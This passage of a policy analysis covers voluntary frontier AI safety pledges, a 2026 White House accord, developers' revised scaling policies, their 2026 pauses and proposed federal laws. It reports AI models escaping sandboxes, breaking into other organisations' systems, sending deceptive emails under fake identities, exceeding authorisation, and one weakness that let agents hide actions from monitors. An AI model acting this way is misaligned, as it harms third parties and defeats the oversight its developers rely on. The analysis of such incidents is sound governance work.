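In May 2024, 16 organisations agreed to the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. A voluntary pledge could cover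 this group more easily than a law, because no single government could have bound all of its members.

Each signer promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risk below them. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or release the model. This tied test results to a decision, which filled the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found in the White House text.

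But each company would choose its own thresholds, and could change its approach later if it told the public and gave reasons. Suppose a developer says it will not release a model that can plan a serious cyberattack without help. If it later builds such a model, it could move the threshold, publish an explanation and release the model, and could reasonably argue that it had kept the Seoul pledge.

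The text also requires signers to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and conduct, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders take no part. The two governments set no penalty for a company that missed the deadline or ignored its own framework.

The companies had almost nine months to publish their frameworks but left it until close to the deadline. On 10 February 2025, with the Paris summit under way, they had "started to publish" them, according to *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025). Hersey called the responses patchy but didn't count how many were missing.

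Lisa Soder, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, complained at the summit about phrases such as "we may decide" to share information with governments. A developer that says only that it may share information doesn't break its commitment by sharing none. She wanted legislators to turn the commitments into law.

The companies had also interpreted the pledge differently. Sara Hooker of Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, said her company had concentrated on privacy, security and how its models work across languages, while others wrote about "more sci fi, long-term risks". Cohere's concerns are reasonable for its customers but an odd answer to a pledge about severe risks, and they make its response hard to compare with the others.

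Another voluntary scheme was meant to fix this. The G7 group of rich countries had a code of conduct for AI developers. Just before the summit, the OECD, an international economic organisation, opened a website where developers could answer a common set of questions about the code. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed to submit answers by 15 April 2025. Common questions make it easier to spot a company that avoids one, just as the table of car makers' progress made it easier to spot those that were behind on automatic braking. But the comparison still depends on what each company chooses to write, whereas a buyer can check whether a car has automatic braking.

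### Government testing before release

Meanwhile the American government had begun to test some models itself. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department examine their models. They were the only signers that Wang and colleagues credited with sharing information with the government. Google, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, made similar agreements in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

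By then the centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff could see what the models could do. These evaluations are better evidence about a model than its developer's own report. But they don't show whether the developer is keeping its other promises, and they lead only to what CAISI calls "voluntary product improvements". Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis.

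On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added a second route. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, leads work on a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before giving early access to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

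The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing. Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed for a much longer review.

Officials presented the detailed framework at the White House on 4 August 2026 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Those present agreed to it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping it secret in September.

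Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), it covers models that are at the forefront of the field, pose a national security risk and are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights to itself. One source said officials had not clearly defined either of the first two conditions. Companies were to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and their own employees would reportedly have limited access to a model during its review. That would constrain developers, because they use unreleased models internally. One such model was involved in the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

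The framework's rules could be public even if the NSA's test stayed secret. Keeping the test secret is easy to defend, because publishing it would let developers train their models to do well on it and would show foreign governments what the NSA was looking for. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, said of the rules, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Nuclear operators also keep their grades secret, but every chief executive in the industry sees them, whereas only a handful of AI companies attended this briefing.

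The secrecy also worries smaller developers, particularly those that publish their model weights. Customers may prefer models that the government has reviewed, and open models apparently can't go through the review. A voluntary scheme could then raise rivals' costs much as a law can. Others think the exclusion helps developers of open models, since they have one less obligation to meet. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the scheme to become compulsory in practice and calls it a "de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray says, more mildly, that a scheme most companies join can become the standard for judging those that don't.

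Britain has been more open about some of its tests. Its AI Security Institute reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its evaluations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models had created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. The episode shows what a government tester can tell the public when it chooses to, and that testing can do harm if the tester doesn't contain the model.

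### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier joint pledges, did not sign.

The accord has four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This monitoring covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these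 controls work and fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from both and make sure that their findings are dealt with.

The 2023 commitments included no outside check except the promise to draw on independent experts in red-teaming. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, and might choose a lenient one, as banks shopped around for generous credit ratings. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board, with no mention of the public.

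The auditor must determine whether the controls "are operating as intended", so an AI developer with modest controls could pass, just as a chemical company with modest goals could get its certificate.

The promise about hacking is more demanding because it names a result. If a company notices that a model has broken into its computers, no auditor is needed to establish that it happened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such incidents by early August 2026. In Meta's case, according to Nolan, an outside firm called Irregular misconfigured a security test and gave the model unintended access to the internet. The model then broke into another company's system and made unauthorised changes. Irregular emphasised that the model had not escaped from a closed test environment, but the accord's wording would still cover this kind of accident because the access was unintended.

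The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He said he would name someone to oversee it, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. Its main task is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

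### What supporters and critics made of it

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for developing their products safely. He thought this far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. He is probably right about the wait, since President Xi of China had visited Washington the week before and the only concrete result on AI was a plan for experts from both countries to start talking. But the realistic alternative to the accord was an American law, which doesn't need China's consent.

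Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was cautious when he signed. "The technology has very real risks," he said, and the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion.

Critics mainly objected that the text was vague. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive", because companies could define safety for themselves and faced no consequences for a breach. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* also quotes Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, who objected that key terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" had no definition or measure. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had made the same complaint about the 2023 commitments and recommended precise wording that outsiders could check.

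Sanger says the companies spent years building layers of early warning, and that by their own accounts those layers failed over the summer, when they learned of most incidents only afterwards. He adds that drug companies are not allowed to approve their own drugs, and Boeing is not allowed to certify its own aircraft. A supporter could reply that outside auditors and board committees are meant to catch what internal teams miss. That would work only if the auditors saw more than the developers did and the board acted on what they found.

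The accord may also require little of its signers. Sanger writes that many of the companies were already taking the steps it describes. He credits it with one advance on 2023, a commitment to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm during development. Amodei had proposed this earlier in September, but the four layers as published call only for an independent auditor or evaluator, who could do the job in occasional visits.

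The signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That is vaguer than the 2023 commitments, which the companies expected regulation to replace. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, read the accord as an agreement not to be regulated. Most of the leading American developers joined it, and in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, broad membership weakened support for regulation more than any other factor tested. But the accord was also widely mocked, and the experiments did not test the effect of mockery, so the accord may have done less to forestall a law than their results would suggest.

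Competition law could limit how far the companies cooperate. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise competition-law questions. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. American egg producers faced a similar accusation over their shared cage standard.

### The deadlines agreed in December

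The accord included no dates. Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December 2026 and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) reported.

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls over how their models behave |
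| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates, such as the end-of-December deadline for hiring an auditor, make the accord easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, most of which had no deadline. The last item is harder to check because the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting on time, so a company whose board meets in March could still claim to have kept its word.

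The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to measure a company against. The gap could be useful if the auditors help write demanding standards. But the statement, as CNA reported it, doesn't specify whether all six companies will have the same standards, what the standards must contain, or whether anyone outside the companies will see them.

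## Frontier AI developers: what happened to promises of restraint when rivals pressed

Hiring an auditor or forming a board committee, as the White House accord requires, costs an AI developer little. A developer that delays a model may lose customers and its place among the leaders, so a promise to delay is a harder test of whether pledges last. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind and withdrew it in February 2026, citing competition. Later that year OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back some training or releases, but by early August all three had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

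### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels required stricter precautions for more dangerous models. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrew its precautions. For example, if Anthropic had trained a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and could not yet protect the weights from theft, it would have had to pause training of stronger models even if a competitor carried on.

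Anthropic could amend the policy, and did so several times before it removed this commitment, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 the company allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had left too little time for better testing. In May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that one level of security had to stop, arguing that few employees could steal a model, so the change would not affect the risk much.

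Both reasons may be sound. But the company wrote the promise, decided when to change it and justified the change itself, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was correcting a mistake or backing out of the commitment.

The change in February 2026 was much larger. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic said it had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. It now considered this a mistake, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

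Anthropic also told Business Insider that it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's argument depends on how much a pause would help a careless developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless one's add 5, for a total of 6. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 5. But if its customers and researchers move to the careless developer, and that developer's models then add 7 points, the total is higher than before the pause. The argument is therefore strongest where customers can switch easily and the careless developer is close behind, and weak where a pause would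 last only a few weeks.

Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while others moved ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". This means it gave up the promise before any such pause had tested it, because it expected competition to make the promise too damaging to keep.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered Anthropic's revision of the policy a broken commitment, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. They also asked why any other developer should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3 the policy's most significant update so far.

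Openly withdrawing a promise the company no longer intends to keep has some merit, since outsiders would otherwise go on relying on it. Anthropic also appears to have stayed within the Seoul commitments, which let a company change its approach if it told the public and gave reasons. But customers, employees and lawmakers had more than two years to treat the original promise as firm, and some may have seen less need for a law because of it.

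### The conditions that replaced it

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in some circumstances, most of which depend on its competitors. The table gives the terms in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
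| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own precautions match or exceed theirs overall |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

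The table leaves out the case in which competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay in that case, although competitive pressure is greatest then. A single careless competitor releases it from the second promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Anthropic would need strong evidence about each of these developers that was close to building a highly capable model.

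In the two-firm game, this amounts to an offer to keep the standard as long as the other firm does. Such an offer can work if each firm can see what the other is doing, but AI developers mostly can't. Anthropic warns that it often won't have the information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead can also lapse before the safety work is done. Suppose Anthropic leads its nearest competitor by eight months, needs ten months to finish its safeguards, and considers a lead of two months or less insignificant. A six-month delay would cut the lead to two months, and Anthropic would be free to resume with four months of safety work left.

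None of this applies until a model counts as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

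In July Anthropic clarified that this second test measures the overall rate of progress. If AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress dwindle, and the overall rate stays steady, the models have not crossed the threshold under this test.

Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, a statement it added in April. It could still do the right thing under that wording, but nobody could show that it had broken such a promise. It makes some promises that apply whatever its competitors do, including one to keep its protections against amateurs who want to make chemical or biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

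Anthropic also added new checks. It now publishes regular reports on its models' risks, and outside reviewers of those reports can publish their disagreements. About once a year, another outside body is to examine whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. That review doesn't cover results, so it has the same weakness as the chemical companies' certificates.

### What other developers say about rivals

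OpenAI had made its safeguards partly dependent on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in an area of dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

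The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's standard to that of a careless competitor. The condition about overall risk may not help much either. Suppose a competitor's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack to 10 per cent. If OpenAI then drops a safeguard, the chance might rise by only half a percentage point, because attackers can already use the competitor's model. OpenAI could reasonably call that insignificant. If four more developers did the same, with the same effect, the chance would reach 12.5 per cent.

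The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). The requirement to announce any change is its best feature, because outsiders would at least learn that the standard had fallen. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and an internal safety group makes recommendations but cannot block a release.

The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers want this flexibility because a fixed standard, though clear and consistent, could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The alternative is to assess how much danger a model adds to what already exists. By that test, a model seems to add less danger when other developers are more careless.

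Google takes this second approach without the conditions that OpenAI attached. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists what the company weighs when deciding whether it can release a model that people might misuse, including the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers its own release likely to add little risk. The passage doesn't require Google to announce that it has relied on this reasoning, or to remain safer than the competitor.

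Google may also consider its protection of a model's weights adequate if it matches what other developers do for similar models. If every developer did this, they could all be satisfied with too little security. Google is stricter about models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It does not list other companies' safeguards as a reason to release those models, although it may still compare its security with that of competitors.

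Like Anthropic, Google argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds some improvements in the latest version but says it still relies on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

Meta removed an explicit promise to stop development from its framework. An early version said that if a model reached the critical level of risk and could not be made safe, "we will stop development" and take the measures listed in a table. The equivalent sentence in the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, promises only the measures in the table. Elsewhere, it says that Meta would develop or deploy a dangerous model once it had put safeguards in place and tested them, so the edit doesn't prove that Meta has given up on stopping.

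Meta also compares each new model with similar ones, including those from other companies, to anticipate risks and choose safeguards. This is sensible, because an accident with one model can reveal a risk in another. Unlike OpenAI and Google, Meta does not present the comparison as a reason to accept weaker safeguards.

### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI held back the most, or at least described what it did in the most detail. It started holding back after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The table draws on OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and on later news reports. Reinforcement learning, which appears in two rows, is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

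| When it began or became public | What OpenAI held back | How long | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | A limited form of code execution returned fairly quickly, and other work case by case | The Hugging Face attack |
| 7 August | Work on Astra, an unreleased model, that did not meet new security controls | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August | Astra might have reached the critical level of hacking ability |
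| 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Time to strengthen security and monitoring after the attack and the findings on Astra |
| 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August, by OpenAI's later account | Smaller runs first, to gather evidence that models behaved as intended |
| September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet |

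OpenAI said that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but estimated that monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Monitoring continues to need that computing power after a pause ends.

OpenAI used the September pause to attack its own defences. It set teams of agents to escape their restricted environments, and they succeeded in several ways, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses and had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security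 overhaul* (2026) reported that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Press reports in late September said the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series, and Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns.

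A company that stops an outside evaluation loses information about its model but no sales, while one that shelves a finished model gives up revenue and may lose customers. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore probably a greater commercial sacrifice than a two-week pause, though the size of that sacrifice depends on how much better the model was than those OpenAI was already selling.

### Why they held back

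OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence that an earlier promise made a difference. In its framework, the company had said it would halt further development if a model reached the critical level for hacking, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused the work that did not meet its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

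But the promise only required OpenAI to halt until it had specified safeguards, which it could write itself. It announced stricter controls the same day it warned about Astra, and work that met them could continue. In 2025 it had also written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the critical level. In August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, it was still promising to revise the framework.

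OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before the company discovered Astra's abilities. Astra was not involved, but the attack had shown what less capable models could do, and OpenAI might have been less cautious without it.

The incidents themselves better explain OpenAI's other pauses. OpenAI restricted its research runs immediately after the July attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to a model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where a developer tests it. The September pause followed another escape.

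OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, but it also closed a gap in its monitoring only after an accident. Before the attack, the company concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

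A developer also has selfish reasons to stop a model that breaks out of its test environment. The model might damage the developer's own systems or expose its secrets, and the victims might sue. Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents much more than pollution, possibly because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant. Pauses after an escape may also be self-interested, so they don't show that a developer would stop a model that was dangerous mainly to other people, such as one that could help a customer design a weapon.

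Government pressure could have contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause. Officials presented their testing framework to OpenAI and other developers on 4 August, three days before the announcement about Astra, and OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test the model. But the framework was voluntary, and OpenAI said it chose the date because it had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before. The pressure may have had more effect on how much OpenAI told the public than on whether it paused.

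Investigators and investors in any coming share sale could also have influenced all three companies. A developer whose model has just attacked another company would want to show both groups that it had responded. These motives would strengthen its reaction to the incident and be hard to separate from it. They would be easier to detect if a developer paused before a share sale when nothing had gone wrong.

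A company that is well ahead also loses little by pausing. A two-week pause used up about an eighth of OpenAI's lead if it was four months ahead of its nearest competitor, but two-thirds if it was three weeks ahead. OpenAI did not mention competitors in either of its August announcements, so readers can't tell from them which position it thought it was in. Competitors' own delays would have reduced the loss further.

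None of these cases shows a developer giving up ground to a rival when no incident had occurred. OpenAI came closest when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results, before the model could harm any customers. But reports of that decision appeared during the September pause, after two escapes in one summer, when releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been unusually hard to defend. Anthropic said in February that no developer had yet paused for safety while others moved ahead without strong protections, which suggests that there were no earlier examples either.

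This is partly a problem of evidence. A developer that delayed a model because of a worrying test result might never announce it, and outsiders would notice only a late release. The known cases are also few and close together, and they fit both a developer that takes its promises seriously and one that reacts only to accidents.

### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Amodei called on the leading developers to slow frontier development. This was consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping its own promise, because if a careful company cannot safely slow down alone, it needs the others to slow down too. Semafor had reported in February that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without help from regulators.

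Anthropic could act on one of Amodei's proposals without waiting for an agreement. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this. An embedded evaluator could see how staff handled a warning while a model was still in training, whereas most reviewers see only a finished model or a written report. Such evaluators could also help developers reassure one another. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on strong evidence about its competitors, and an independent evaluator inside each company would be a more reliable source than a press release.

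The outside review in Anthropic's policy is more limited. Reviewers read the company's risk reports with few redactions and can criticise them in public, but they depend largely on what the company chooses to include.

OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to carry out a pilot review earlier in the year. They published the results on 22 October. The Straits Times reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

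The pilot shows that OpenAI can give outsiders enough access to find serious problems. It doesn't show that the company has carried out its September promise, because the review ended and the promise was for an evaluator who stays. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its safeguards in live operation, but they had not verified the fixes. An evaluator still working inside the company could have done so.

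## Frontier AI developers: what they ask governments to require

OpenAI and Anthropic have only promised to admit outside evaluators, but a law could force every frontier developer to do so. Both companies asked Congress for binding safety rules in 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied against a milder law in California. Anthropic had supported that law, but when its own draft of a federal law leaked in October 2026, some supporters of regulation thought the draft would leave the public less safe than existing law does.

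### How the companies treated the state laws

In 2023 OpenAI called on the government to license the most powerful AI models, but it was less enthusiastic about the rules California later wrote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and Anthropic became the first large AI company to back it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

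Anthropic argued that without the bill, developers with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety programmes to compete, which is the problem in the two-firm game.

In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) instead asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had already done both, so it could have satisfied California without doing anything new. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company also lobbied against SB 53.

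SB 53 passed anyway and took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft. They generally have 15 days to tell the state about a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their models' capabilities and risks. Illinois passed a related law, SB 315, in 2026.

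OpenAI changed its position after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 it asked California to go beyond SB 53 and require developers to monitor their models during training and testing. On 9 September its head of global affairs published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more Californian bills. Two deal with independent assessors and AI auditors, one with chatbots that children use as companions, and one with the screening of orders for synthetic genes.

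California's legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's endorsement could influence only the governor's decision. Lehane admits that the company had not backed some of them before, and says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

Since then, the two companies have sometimes disagreed on how far a state should go. Anthropic supported a Massachusetts safety bill, while OpenAI objected to its wording on AI and suggested a requirement closer to Illinois's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Lehane nevertheless lists independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI has supported. Both accounts can be true, because a company can favour audits in general but resist a particular version.

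### The proposals of 2026

The table compares what the two companies asked for with the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced in July. OpenAI's row combines Lehane's September call with the plan it built on, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's rows cover the Advanced AI Framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026) and its draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Some of the rules apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

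| Proposal | Who is covered | Tests | Outside evaluators | Who could stop a model, and when | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June and September | The "handful" of well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems | Common national tests | Independent assessments under national standards | Governments would set shared limits for slowing or stopping; the September call names no authority or threshold | States act until Congress does; Congress can then adopt the rules they share |
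| Anthropic's framework, June | Developers that train models with over 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | At least one, which publishes a review | An agency, directly or through a court, if evaluations are missing or inadequate, or find a significant risk of catastrophe | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and only on the same matters |
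| Anthropic's draft bill, October | The largest frontier developers, following the framework | Serious risks | Registered with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them | A federal judge, at the department's request, for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Overrides state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents |
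| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers that train models with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Developers assess catastrophic risks against thresholds they publish | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed evaluators as well for the largest | The Commerce Secretary, by temporary order, with the same figures for deaths and damage | Bars new state duties in the same three areas |

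The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on what each new model can do and the risks it poses. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check that it is doing so. A developer counts as large if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.

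The third tier covers companies with revenue of more than $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, again over three years. These companies must also retain a government-licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months on whether their precautions are good enough. This requirement goes further than the chemical companies' certificates did.

The standard for acceptable risk in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) could be lenient. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. If evaluators simply multiplied likelihood by size, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 10 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $50 billion.

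An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary can renew the final order only after a new finding of danger. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. Anyone who violates an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

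### The backlash against Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, however urgent the danger. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports, citing Politico, that no other federal agency could suspend a model on its own.

Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, argues that the department would rarely win. It would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would give the department's opinion no special weight and would have to consider the harm to the developer. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes several critics, including Calvin.

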